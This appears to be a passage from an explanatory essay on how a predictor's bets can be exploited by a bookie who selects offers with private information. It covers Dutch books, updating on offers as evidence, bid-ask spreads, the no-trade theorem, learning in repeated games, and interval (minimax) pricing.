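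The same is true for every θ and every m, because the error adds to her gain on one side exactly what it takes away on the other:

½[θ − (m − ε)] + ½[(m + ε) − θ] = ε.

Over 100 tosses of the fair coin, she expects to finish 1 ticket ahead of the bookie who flips for the side, and about 5.4 tickets behind the bookie who picks the side by looking at θ. Her margin of 0.01, her beliefs and her rule are the same in both games.

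*When being right doesn't pay* (Pruss, 2019) gives an example in which selection hurts the better-informed of two bettors. A house tosses two fair coins and offers a bet that pays 10 dollars if the first lands heads and costs 16 dollars if the second does. Alice has seen neither coin, so she values the bet at 5 − 8 = −3 dollars and declines. Bob has seen that the first coin is heads, so he values it at 10 − 8 = 2 dollars and accepts.

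If the house offers this bet every round, Bob accepts whenever the first coin is heads, which is half the time, and gains an average of 1 dollar per round. But the house could instead peek at the coins and offer this bet only when both are heads, with a trivial bet worth a penny otherwise. Bob then pays 6 dollars each time he gets the main offer, an average of 1.50 dollars per round, while Alice pays nothing. Bob is right about the first coin, but he mistakenly still gives the second coin a 1/2 probability of heads when the house offers him this bet only if it landed heads.

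### Quoting a price to someone who has peeked

The example of the friend who peeks at a fair coin is also a simple argument against de Finetti's requirement that a rational agent be willing to either buy or sell at her price. If the bettor offers to do both at 1/2 after the friend has looked, the friend will buy a ticket on heads from her when the coin shows heads and sell her one when it shows tails, so she will lose half the ticket's payout every time.

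She can't fix this by quoting a lower price for buying and a higher price for selling, as in Smith's scheme. If she offers to buy at 0.2 and sell at 0.8, the friend sells to her at 0.2 after tails and buys from her at 0.8 after heads, so she loses 0.2 either way. The loss disappears only if she buys at 0 and sells at 1, which amounts to quoting no price.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to standing quotes, where she has no chance to react to the friend's choice of bet. It doesn't settle what she should do when the friend proposes one particular bet, because the proposal can change her probability before she answers.

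Commercial bookmakers face this problem from the other side, because they post the prices and their customers choose which bets to make. According to a comment by the writer Gwern on Rischel's *Bets and updating* (2019), bookmakers worry constantly about informed bettors but also want to learn from their wagers, so they try to limit these bettors to small amounts and then revise the odds. They can also close accounts. Limiting stakes protects bookmakers against selection because it caps how much an informed customer can win at any one price.

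Grünwald and Halpern noticed the same possibility in a more abstract setting. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, an agent makes an observation but doesn't know how it relates to the quantity she must predict. If the payoffs cannot depend on the observation, she can safely ignore it, and her average loss will be what she expects. They add in the closing discussion that if gains are possible and an adversary can know the true distribution, the adversary can use the observation to decide whether the agent gets to play. They left this case for future work. Their 2014 paper analyzes a bookie who picks the distribution either before or after the observation, but the agent plays in both games.

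Suppose the predictor knows that a coin-tossing machine produces heads 60% of the time. A lamp on the machine is red on half of the tosses and green on the other half. Heads has a probability of 0.3 when the lamp is red and 0.9 when it is green, but the predictor doesn't know this, so she ignores the lamp. If she can buy a ticket that pays 1 on heads for 0.5 on every toss, she loses an average of 0.2 on red tosses and gains an average of 0.4 on green ones. Her overall average gain is 0.1 per ticket, as she expects. But a bookie who understands the lamp can refuse to sell when it is green. The predictor then loses an average of 0.2 per ticket, even though the price hasn't changed.

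An adversary has a reason to keep the agent out of the game only if she can gain by playing. In a betting game, her gains in good rounds offset her losses in bad ones, so a bookie who can cancel the good rounds can turn a profitable rule into a losing one.

### Where the bookie's edge comes from

So far the bookie has known θ and m exactly. In practice her advantage may come from private information, from a better model of data that both players have, or from knowing the predictor's prior. These advantages work differently, so a predictor who wants to protect herself needs to know which one the bookie has.

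A little private information adds a lot to the bookie's profit. In the fresh-coin example, the predictor has seen no tosses and prices every ticket at 1/2. The table shows the bookie's mean profit per coin if she knows that m = 1/2 and has some information that the predictor lacks.

| What only the bookie has seen | Mean profit per coin |
|---|---|
| One earlier toss | 0.167 |
| Eight earlier tosses | 0.222 |
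| θ itself | 0.250 |
| The result of the toss they are betting on | 0.500 |

After a single toss that lands tails, the bookie values a ticket at 1/3 and can sell it at 1/2, for an expected profit of 1/6. That is two thirds of what she would expect to make if she knew θ exactly. To profit, she only needs a better-than-even guess about which side of m the true value lies on.

A bookie can profit from having a better model of data that both players see. In an example from *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (2021), the data are two observations, and one player sets a price of 7/9 for a bet that pays 1 if an interval computed from them contains an unknown quantity. According to the paper, this price is coherent if the opposite bet costs 2/9. But when the two observations are equal, the interval contains the quantity only a third of the time. An opponent who knows this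 can sell the bet at 7/9 whenever the observations are equal, and gain an average of 4/9 per sale.

Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, work out an example with a coin. An agent knows that the probability of heads, p, is between 0.1 and 0.5, and that tosses are independent. To price bets on a pair of tosses, the agent averages the probabilities for p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, which gives 0.13 for two heads and 0.17 for heads followed by tails. The opponent sells the agent a ticket that pays 100 dollars on two heads, for 13 dollars. The opponent also buys a ticket that pays 150 dollars on heads followed by tails, for 25.50 dollars. Both prices are fair by the agent's own numbers. The opponent's expected profit in dollars is

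−250p² + 150p − 12.5.

The opponent's expected profit is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and positive between them, with a maximum of 10 dollars at p = 0.3. The opponent knows no more about p than the agent does, yet can't lose on average. Kyburg and Pittarelli call such an agent "booked in expectation".

The agent sets the prices that a Bayesian would set if she were certain that p was either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The agent's error is to give no probability to the values in between, although she knows they are possible. If she spread her prior evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, her prices would be different, and the opponent would lose an average of 6.67 dollars on the same pair of trades if p were 0.1 or 0.5. The opponent would still profit if p were in the middle of the range, but would have to know that it was there.

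The theorem discussed by Eaton and Freedman implies the same limit for any bookie who relies on a better model of shared data. She profits against a predictor with a proper prior only if her model is right about where θ is likely to be, and she loses money if it is wrong.

**Knowing the predictor's prior.** If the bookie knows the prior and the record, she can calculate m, but this alone earns her nothing. If she knows that m = 0.6 but has no opinion about whether θ is higher or lower, she can't tell which side to offer.

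Knowing m can be worth a lot to a bookie who also knows θ. Suppose she knows the coin is fair but considers every value of m between 0 and 1 equally likely. She can still avoid losing on average by selling only above 0.5 and buying only below it. Prices close to 0.5 attract many predictors but earn little from each, so her best plan is to sell at 0.75 and buy at 0.25. A quarter of predictors then buy from her and a quarter sell to her. She makes an average of 0.25 from each of them, or 0.125 per predictor overall. If she knew m, she could set her price right next to it and make 0.25 per predictor, twice as much. A predictor who keeps her prior and her record private can therefore reduce her losses, though she can't eliminate them.

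A bookie with no opinion about the coin can also profit from knowing two predictors' prices if she can trade with both. Metzger simulated a game like this in *Simulating a Statistics Head-to-Head Rumble*. Each round had a new coin with a uniformly random θ, and most of the bettors saw 14 tosses of it. The bookie looked for pairs of bettors whose prices differed. She sold a 100-dollar ticket on heads to the bettor with the higher price for heads and a 100-dollar ticket on tails to the other, and kept the difference in price however the coin landed.

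The most useful results come from pairs in which one bettor knew θ. That bettor pays exactly what a ticket is worth and breaks even on average, so the bookie's entire profit comes from the other bettor and averages 100 dollars times the error in the other bettor's price. In these pairs, Metzger's bookie made about 8.40 dollars per bet against a bettor who used the observed fraction of heads, 33 dollars against one who named prices at random, and 36 dollars against a Bayesian with a badly mistaken Beta(13, 100) prior. These profits agree well with the average errors one can calculate for the three bettors.

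The rest of the results are harder to use. Metzger read the profit rates off charts, and some of the entries for nearly identical bettors differ by a factor of ten. Metzger also ranked each bettor by the bookie's average profit from all the pairs that included that bettor, and the one who knew θ ranked only in the middle. In a second simulation, Metzger let the bookie bet in both directions and expected this bettor to become the hardest to exploit, but the bettor's rank hardly changed. The ranking doesn't show who loses money, because the bookie's profit from a pair depends only on the gap between the two prices. A bettor who knows θ can therefore belong to a very profitable pair without contributing any of the profit.

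## What changes when the Bayesian treats an offer as evidence

A Bayesian can reasonably reply that the posterior bettor suffers these losses because she left out some of her data, the offer itself. Bayes's rule applies to all the evidence a person has, and an offer is evidence whenever its probability depends on how the coin lands. A strategic Bayesian therefore updates on the offer too.

### How far an offer moves the price

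Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it. With probability π the bookie has peeked, and then she offers only the losing side, offering to sell a ticket if the coin shows tails and to buy one if it shows heads. Otherwise she chooses at random whether to offer to sell or to buy. She sets the price without regard to the coin.

If the coin shows tails, the probability of an offer to sell is π + (1 − π)/2 = (1 + π)/2. If it shows heads, only a bookie who hasn't peeked would offer to sell, so the probability is (1 − π)/2. Heads and tails were equally likely beforehand, and these two probabilities add up to 1, so Bayes's rule gives

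P(heads | offer to sell) = (1 − π)/2, and by symmetry P(heads | offer to buy) = (1 + π)/2.

The strategic Bayesian therefore buys only at prices below (1 − π)/2 and sells only at prices above (1 + π)/2. At π = 1/2, she buys only below 1/4 and sells only above 3/4. At π = 1, she never trades, because an offer to sell means the ticket is worthless and an offer to buy means it will pay 1.

Her two prices look like the ones in Smith's scheme, but they come from exact probabilities rather than vagueness about the coin. She has one probability for heads if the bookie offers to sell and another if the bookie offers to buy.

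The table assumes prices drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A ticket that the bookie offers to sell is worth v = (1 − π)/2, and buying at every price below v earns an average of v²/2, or (1 − π)²/8. The posterior bettor buys at every price up to 1/2 and earns an average of 1/8 − π/4. These averages are the same when the bookie offers to buy.

| π | Buys only below | Sells only above | Strategic Bayesian's gain per offer | Posterior bettor's gain per offer |
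|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.008 | −0.063 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.125 |

Updating on the offer makes little difference to the predictor if the bookie rarely peeks. If the bookie usually peeks, updating turns a loss into a small gain, and most of the improvement comes from declining bets.

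### The same spread on a stock exchange

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, derived this kind of spread for a dealer in shares. The dealer, whom they call a specialist, posts an ask price at which customers can buy one share and a bid price at which they can sell one. Anonymous customers arrive one at a time. Some are insiders with private information, and others are liquidity traders, who trade for personal reasons such as a promotion or the loss of a job. The dealer is in the predictor's position because the customer chooses whether to buy or sell.

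For a ticket on a fair coin, suppose a fraction π of the customers are insiders who know the result, and the liquidity traders buy or sell with equal chance whatever the price. If the dealer asks A, she loses 1 − A to an insider with probability π/2 and gains A − 1/2 from a liquidity trader with probability (1 − π)/2. She breaks even when

π(1 − A) = (1 − π)(A − 1/2), which gives A = (1 + π)/2.

The ask price is the dealer's probability of heads given that the next customer buys, so she has no reason to regret selling at that price. By the same reasoning, the bid price is (1 − π)/2. The ask and bid prices equal the strategic Bayesian's limits.

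In this model, everyone is risk-neutral, the dealer has no trading costs, competition holds her expected profit on each trade to zero, and she knows how common insiders are. The insiders' profits come from the liquidity traders, who lose an average of π/2 per ticket.

The dealer also learns from each trade. With π = 0.2, her first ask price is 0.6. If a customer buys, her probability of heads becomes 0.6, and she raises the ask price to about 0.69. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the spread shrinks toward zero over many trades, as long as buying and selling both remain reasonably likely, because the insiders' trades gradually reveal what they know.

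The market can also close. In another of their examples, the liquidity traders care about the price. If the most they would pay for a ticket is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fraction 1 − A of them will buy at A. The break-even price rises to 1/(2(1 − π)), which is 0.625 at π = 0.2 and reaches 1 at π = 1/2. Once half the customers are insiders, the dealer can't break even at any price below 1. A closed market tends to stay closed because there are no trades to reveal new information.

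### The no-trade theorem

The strategic Bayesian can make money in the table because a bookie who hasn't peeked will sell a ticket worth 0.5 for 0.2. A bookie who wants to win wouldn't make that offer. If the bookie offers only bets that look good to her, an offer to sell below 1/2 reveals that she has seen tails, even if π is tiny, so the predictor should refuse it.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general theorem of this kind. It makes four assumptions:

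- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- The traders start from a Pareto-optimal position, meaning that before anyone receives private information, no trade could make one of them better off without making another worse off.
- They agree on how likely each private signal is given each state of affairs that matters to the payoffs, though they may disagree about how likely those states are.
- It is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

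Under these conditions, private information cannot lead to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to no trade. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade.

The proof is simple for a money bet between two people with the same prior. In every situation compatible with their common knowledge that both accept, the predictor's expected gain given her private information is at least zero. Her average gain over all these situations is therefore at least zero, and so is the bookie's. One player's gain is the other's loss, so both averages must be exactly zero.

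Milgrom and Stokey also give an example in which updating on the other person's acceptance is not enough unless both players carry the reasoning through. Two players consider an even one-dollar bet. The first wins if A happens and the second wins if B happens. There is also a signal from 1 to 5, with these joint probabilities:

| Signal | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
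| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first player learns only which of the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the signal. The second learns only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. Suppose the signal is 3. The first player gives A a probability of 2/3, and the second gives B a probability of 2/3, so both want to bet.

A slightly more careful first player asks whether the second player would accept at both 3 and 4. She would if she follows her own probabilities (at 4 she gives B a probability of 5/9), so her acceptance seems to reveal nothing. The second player reasons the same way, and they still bet.

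But a fully rational first player would refuse at {1, 2}. The second player refuses when the signal is 1, so if the second player accepts, the signal must be 2, which favours B. Likewise, the second player should refuse at {4, 5}. The first player, at {3, 4}, can therefore see that the second will accept only if the signal is 3, where A and B are equally likely. The bet that seemed to favour her two to one has an expected value of zero, and she declines it if she dislikes risk even slightly.

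The theorem assumes that the players start from a Pareto-optimal position, which limits how far it applies to the original coin, whose θ is unknown. If the predictor's prior gives 0.6 for heads, the bookie's gives 0.5, and neither has private information, both will trade a ticket at 0.55. The theorem doesn't rule out this trade, because their starting position isn't Pareto-optimal. It implies only that once they have made all the bets they want on their differing opinions, new private information gives them no reason to make more. In the peeking example, both players start at 1/2, so they have no such difference to bet on.

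### When the predictor misjudges the bookie

The strategic Bayesian's prices depend on her estimate of π, which may be wrong. Suppose she thinks π is 0.2 but the bookie peeks 60% of the time. She buys at any price under 0.4, but a ticket this bookie offers to sell is worth only 0.2. If he always sets the price just inside her limit, she loses nearly 0.2 per ticket. The posterior bettor would lose more, nearly 0.3 per ticket.

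If she overestimates π, she misses some good bets but never makes a bad one. For example, if she thinks π is 0.6 and it is really 0.2, she buys tickets only at prices below 0.2, although they are worth 0.4. With uniformly random prices, overestimating or underestimating π reduces her average gain by the square of her error divided by 8, which is 0.02 here. Underestimating π is much worse than overestimating it only if the bookie adjusts prices to her limits.

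If the predictor is unsure about π, she can put a prior on it. For a single offer only the prior's mean matters, so a uniform prior gives the limits 1/4 and 3/4. She can update the prior after seeing how each coin landed, even when she declined the bet. After 20 offers in which the side on offer lost 19 times, she would buy only below 0.09. If it had lost 10 of the 20, she would buy below 0.42.

Whether the prior allows for a hostile opponent matters a great deal. *Coin tossing and adversary resistant priors* describes a genie who lets a player toss gold coins from a pile. Heads earns a wish, and tails destroys the coin. Suppose a wish is worth 10,000 coins and every toss lands tails. With a uniform prior on the chance of heads, the player should stop after losing 9,998 coins. If she starts with a 1% probability that the genie has rigged the game so that heads never comes up, she should stop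 after losing 946.

However, that prior covers only one trick, and a bookie can choose another. Suppose the predictor assumes π is fixed. The bookie behaves neutrally for 20 tosses, and the side on offer loses 10 times. From then on, the bookie peeks every time and sets the price just inside the predictor's limit. The predictor loses about 3.8 tickets over the next ten bets, and by the tenth her buying limit has fallen only from 0.42 to 0.35. She updates correctly given her assumptions, but her prior gave no probability to a bookie who builds up a good record and then exploits it.

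A predictor could add this possibility to her prior, but she would then have to consider how long such a bookie would wait, which depends on how long the bookie expects her to stay suspicious.

### Offers meant to mislead

Some bookies may care more about the predictor's beliefs than her money. Rischel points out that a bettor who updates too little on offers will lose money to better-informed people. He adds that a bettor who adopts the other side's probability as soon as someone offers a five-cent bet is hard to exploit by betting but very easy to fool.

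Rischel's main example has two superintelligences, Omega and Omicron, that can predict both an election and the bettor. Omega mainly wants her money, so it looks for a bet she will accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants her to believe something false about the result, so it looks for a bet she will decline but that will move her beliefs far in the wrong direction. She receives an offer and doesn't know which of them sent it.

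If the Bayesian would accept the offer, it probably came from Omega, so she shouldn't accept. If she would decline and update strongly, it probably came from Omicron, so she shouldn't update. Rischel concludes that she ends up believing the bet is probably extremely good but not wanting to take it. One commenter replied that she would never be in this position, because good enough predictors would foresee that she would neither bet nor update, and wouldn't approach her. Another said that she needs a prior over who is making the offer.

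A prior over motives does resolve a simpler version of the problem. Suppose that with probability w the bookie has peeked and offers the losing side to make money, and with probability u she has peeked and offers the winning side to mislead. Otherwise she picks a side at random. The probability of heads given an offer to sell is then (1 − w + u)/2. If the two motives are equally likely (w = u), the offer is no evidence, and the predictor should stay at 1/2.

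This works only if the bookies ignore the predictor's limits when they set prices. Suppose w = 0.5 and u = 0.3, so that she buys below 0.4. A bookie who knows this limit and wants money will offer to sell at 0.39 after tails. One who knows it and wants to mislead her will offer to sell at 0.41 after heads, expecting her to decline. She should then buy at 0.41 and decline at 0.39, but if the bookies learn that she has changed her rule, they can swap prices, and they can respond in the same way to any fixed limit they know.

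### Two learners who try to predict each other

The problem is easiest to see when both players are learning. Suppose the bookie always peeks and offers a ticket on one side of the coin for 1/2. The predictor must either take it or take a ticket on the other side for the same price. She gains 1/2 if her side wins and loses 1/2 otherwise. The bookie wants to offer the losing side if she will take it, and the winning side if she will switch. This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

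A Bayesian predictor needs a prior over the bookie's strategies, where a strategy specifies what she does after every possible history. But her strategy depends on her beliefs about the predictor's strategy, and the predictor's strategy depends on his beliefs about hers, and so on. If each tries to work out the other's strategy by simulating the other, neither simulation finishes.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players don't need to solve the regress in advance if their priors contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is using. Bayesian players who satisfy this condition and respond optimally to their beliefs learn to predict each other's play. They end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

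Priors that satisfy this condition are surprisingly hard to find, and even one that seems open-minded can fail. Suppose each player believes that the other chooses at random with a fixed but unknown frequency, and starts with a uniform prior over that frequency. A player who expects the other to make one choice 53% of the time should respond to that choice in every round. So each player makes a definite choice in nearly every round and changes it as the record changes. Neither is using a fixed frequency, so each player's prior gives the other's actual strategy a probability of zero.

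Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use this case to explain the difficulty. They add that when players in matching pennies respond to past frequencies, their average behaviour can approach the equilibrium. An observer would then see each choice about half the time, even though each player keeps predicting near-even odds for the other's next move when that move is certain.

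A broader prior cannot cover every strategy either. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that an opponent can defeat any method of predicting their next move by playing left when the method gives "left" a probability of 1/2 or less, and right otherwise. The prediction is then wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

Nachbar's main theorem concerns priors over a limited set of strategies, such as those a short computer program could carry out. The set must treat the players alike, not depend on the payoffs, and include simple variants of its members, such as a strategy with its moves swapped. It must also contain a non-random counterpart to each random strategy. Under these conditions, in matching pennies and many other repeated games, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in the set and also have a best response within the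 set.

In matching pennies, any non-random strategy in the predictor's set has a simple variant that beats it in every round, so the bookie's set includes that variant. If the predictor can learn to predict the variant, she will eventually foresee each loss and want to change her strategy. Her original strategy was therefore not a best response to her beliefs. Randomizing doesn't help, because a random strategy can be optimal only if the non-random strategies it mixes are optimal too.

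According to the abstract of the published version, Nachbar (1997), if the players optimize under such beliefs, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalized the theorem.

Foster and Young's own result doesn't depend on any assumption about priors, or even on Bayesian updating. They suppose that each player's payoffs include a small private component drawn from a continuous range. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both choices are worth exactly the same to her, and with these payoffs the probability of an exact tie is zero. So both players make definite choices. If each predicted the other's choice correctly, one of them would see that she was about to lose and switch. Therefore at least one of them must be predicting badly in almost every round.

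### Partial solutions

Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that Nachbar requires too much. Players need to be able to learn only the play that arises when both respond optimally, not every strategy in the set. This weaker requirement can be met in many coordination games, where an opponent who made a player's strategy fail would also hurt herself. It doesn't help in matching pennies or against a bookie who wants the predictor's money, because in both cases the opponent gains by defeating the player.

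*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) took a different approach, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended it. Both papers give all the players access to a "reflective oracle", an idealized device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. For example, a program can ask whether it is more likely to output heads or tails, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. Instead it answers heads or tails with equal probability, so the program outputs each half the time and neither answer is false.

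Programs with such an oracle can carry out every computable strategy. They can also carry out best responses to suitable priors over all the strategies open to such programs, so Bayesian players can each give positive probability to the other's actual strategy (a "grain of truth"). In a known repeated game, these players converge to approximate equilibrium play. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future therefore come close to making each choice half the time.

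Wyeth and colleagues explain how this fits with the negative results. Their class contains random strategies with no non-random counterpart, which violates one of Nachbar's conditions. It also excludes the arbitrary private payoffs that Foster and Young rely on, and the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs so that two choices have exactly equal value.

However, everyone must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or other partly cooperative groups. It is even harder to justify for a predictor and a bookie who is trying to beat her. *fixed points in mortal population games* mentions another possible solution, infra-Bayesianism, which lets an agent have only a partial model of her opponent instead of a probability for every strategy.

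Even with a complete solution, the predictor would not profit on average from betting against the bookie. In the matching-pennies version of the game, her average gain in equilibrium is zero. Refusing the bet, if she is free to, also gives her zero and doesn't require modelling the bookie.

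## How a minimax predictor bets and what its caution costs

A predictor who doesn't want to model the bookie can replace her prior with a set of possible values for θ. Suppose she knows only that θ lies between l and u, perhaps because the mint that makes these coins guarantees it.

If she buys at price r, her expected loss is r − θ, which is at most r − l, when θ = l. If she sells, her expected loss is at most u − r, and if she abstains, her loss is always 0. Under the minimax loss rule, she therefore acts as the interval predictor, buying when r is below l, selling when r is above u, and abstaining at every price in between.

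An informed bookie cannot make an expected profit from the minimax predictor as long as θ is between l and u. The predictor buys only at prices r below l, and θ is at least l, so every purchase gains her a positive amount, θ − r, on average. She sells only above u, and θ is at most u, so every sale also gains on average. This holds even if the bookie knows θ and chooses offers skillfully. With l = 0.3 and u = 0.7, the bookie can trade only by selling below 0.3 or buying above 0.7, and loses on average either way.

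The argument assumes that the bookie can't see the toss. A bookie who has seen it can still win from a predictor who knows that the coin is fair. The interval has to cover the probability of heads given any information the bookie can use to select her offers, and once she has seen the toss, that probability is always 0 or 1.

An interval from 0 to 1 keeps the predictor safe against everyone, but she can't make money with it. She would buy only at prices below 0 and sell only at prices above 1, so she never bets.

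### Lower and upper prices

The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of agents who have two prices for an uncertain reward. As Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, the lower price is the highest price below which the agent will buy the reward, and the upper price is the lowest price above which she will sell it. For a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, these prices are the event's lower and upper probabilities. If the two prices are equal, she has a single fair price, like de Finetti's agent.

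In Miranda's example, a game-show contestant draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros if it is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. If he is certain only that the urn contains no black balls, he should be willing to pay up to 5,000 euros for this prize and to sell it for anything above 10,000.

An agent with two prices can still fall victim to a Dutch book. Suppose the same draw also has a second prize, worth 9,000 euros for black, 5,000 for red and nothing for green. A contestant who pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second spends 10,500, but the two prizes together never return more than 10,000.

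Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives the condition that rules out Dutch books. Lower prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability distributions. The interval predictor meets this condition because l and u are the lowest and highest probabilities of heads in her set, so she is as safe from Dutch books as a Bayesian is.

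She would also have avoided the trap in Kyburg and Pittarelli's example, where the probability of heads was between 0.1 and 0.5. The probability of two heads could be as low as 0.01, so she would pay less than $1 for the ticket that their agent bought for $13. The probability of heads followed by tails could be as high as 0.25, so she would want more than $37.50 for the ticket that their agent sold for $25.50.

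*Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) explains that in Walley's theory, an agent expresses no preference between buying and selling at a price between her two limits. The minimax loss rule is more definite and has her abstain at such prices. Dow and Werlang (1992) derived the same behaviour for investors in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*. An investor who dislikes uncertainty has a range of prices at which she neither buys an asset nor sells it short, while standard expected utility theory predicts exactly one such price.

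The forum note *Imprecise Probability I* treats the gap between the two prices as a measure of how adversarial a market is. Its example is the spread on a company's shares, which widens around an earnings call because traders expect others to have new private information. This reading fits Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, whose spread grows with the proportion of insiders. But the interval predictor's gap depends only on what she doesn't know about θ, so it is just as wide when the bookie is harmless.

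### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave a general version of this rule and derived it from axioms about preference. Their agent has a utility function v and a set C of probability distributions. She values an act f at

min over P in C of E_P[v(f)],

which is its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, and picks the act with the highest value. If v is simply money and C contains one distribution for each θ from l to u, buying is worth l − r, selling is worth r − u and abstaining is worth 0. The agent is then the interval predictor.

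The motivating case is an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer a bet that pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from A is black to the same bet on B, and they also prefer A when the bet is on red. No single probability fits these preferences, since black and red from B would both need probabilities below one half. The preferences do fit someone who considers a set of distributions and compares the bets by their worst cases. If the chance of black from B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, either bet on B has a worst-case expected value of 30 dollars, compared with 50 for a bet on A.

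Two of the axioms matter most. Certainty-independence requires that if the agent prefers f to g, she still prefers it after mixing each of them with the same sure outcome in the same proportion. The usual axiom of expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any act, which rules out a preference for hedging. Uncertainty aversion requires that if she is indifferent between f and g, she finds a mixture of the two at least as good as either. Mixing can raise the worst case, since each bet on urn B, black or red, could be worth as little as 30 dollars, but a half-and-half mixture of them is worth 50 dollars whatever the urn contains.

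Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy these two axioms and three more standard ones exactly when some v and C represent them in this way. They add that if C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, the rule is Abraham Wald's minimax loss. They distinguish this rule from Savage's minimax regret.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes another explanation of Ellsberg's experiment. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that people avoid urn B because they suspect that someone could manipulate the odds. A game between ordinary Bayesians can then produce the same choices. On this view, people who avoid urn B are treating a neutral bookie as a hostile one.

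### The price of the interval

Let θ = 0.7, and compare a posterior bettor with m = 0.5 and an interval predictor with l = 0.3 and u = 0.7. A neutral bookie draws prices uniformly between 0 and 1. By the earlier formula, the posterior bettor gains

0.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 − (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.25

per offer. The interval predictor buys at the 30% of prices below 0.3, where she gains an average of 0.55, and sells at the 30% above 0.7, where she gains an average of 0.15. Her gain per offer is 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.21.

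| Bookie | Posterior bettor | Interval predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, uniform prices | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Informed | −0.20 | 0 |

Now suppose a fraction s of the offers come from the informed bookie and the rest from the neutral one, and the predictor can't tell them apart. The posterior bettor is ahead if

0.25(1 − s) − 0.20s > 0.21(1 − s),

which simplifies to 0.04 > 0.24s, or s < 1/6. So the posterior bettor does better only if fewer than one offer in six comes from the informed bookie. At exactly one in six, both earn 0.175 per offer. The posterior bettor keeps making a profit until five offers in nine are hostile, so she could be well past the point where she should have switched and still see her money growing.

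The same calculation works for any interval that extends a distance w on either side of m. The posterior bettor buys at prices between m − w and m and sells at prices between m and m + w. Her error in m helps her on one side as much as it hurts her on the other, so her gain from these prices is w² whatever θ is. The interval predictor gives up this gain. If θ is at the edge of the interval, the informed bookie wins w per offer from the posterior bettor. The two predictors do equally well when w²(1 − s) = ws, which gives s = w/(1 + w).

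| Interval around m = 0.5 | Given up per neutral offer | Saved per informed offer, θ at the edge | Break-even share of informed offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 2 in 7 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 in 3 |

Caution costs her little compared with what it saves if she already knows θ fairly well, because halving the width of her uncertainty about θ cuts the cost to a quarter but the saving only to a half. Even a predictor who never bets does better than the posterior bettor when the coin always lands the same way and more than a third of the offers are hostile.

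These shares apply when θ is at the edge of the interval, where the posterior bettor's error is largest. With the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and θ = 0.6, the informed bookie takes only 0.10 per offer and the break-even share rises to 2 in 7. If θ = 0.5, the posterior bettor has the right price, and the interval predictor gives up expected winnings for protection she doesn't need.

Profits also depend on how widely the neutral bookie's prices are spread. If the prices all fall within 0.05 of a θ of 0.5, the interval predictor never trades, while the posterior bettor earns 0.025 per offer. If they all fall within 0.05 of a θ of 0.7, the interval predictor sells only at prices above 0.7 and earns 0.0125 per offer, while the posterior bettor sells at every price and breaks even.

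The interval predictor can also miss a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias, based on an example by the philosopher Adam Elga. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. In terms of tickets, the bookie first offers to buy 25 at 0.6, and then offers to sell 25 at 0.4. The interval predictor with limits 0.3 and 0.7 refuses both offers if she considers each one alone, while the posterior bettor with m = 0.5 accepts both and gains 5 however the coin lands.

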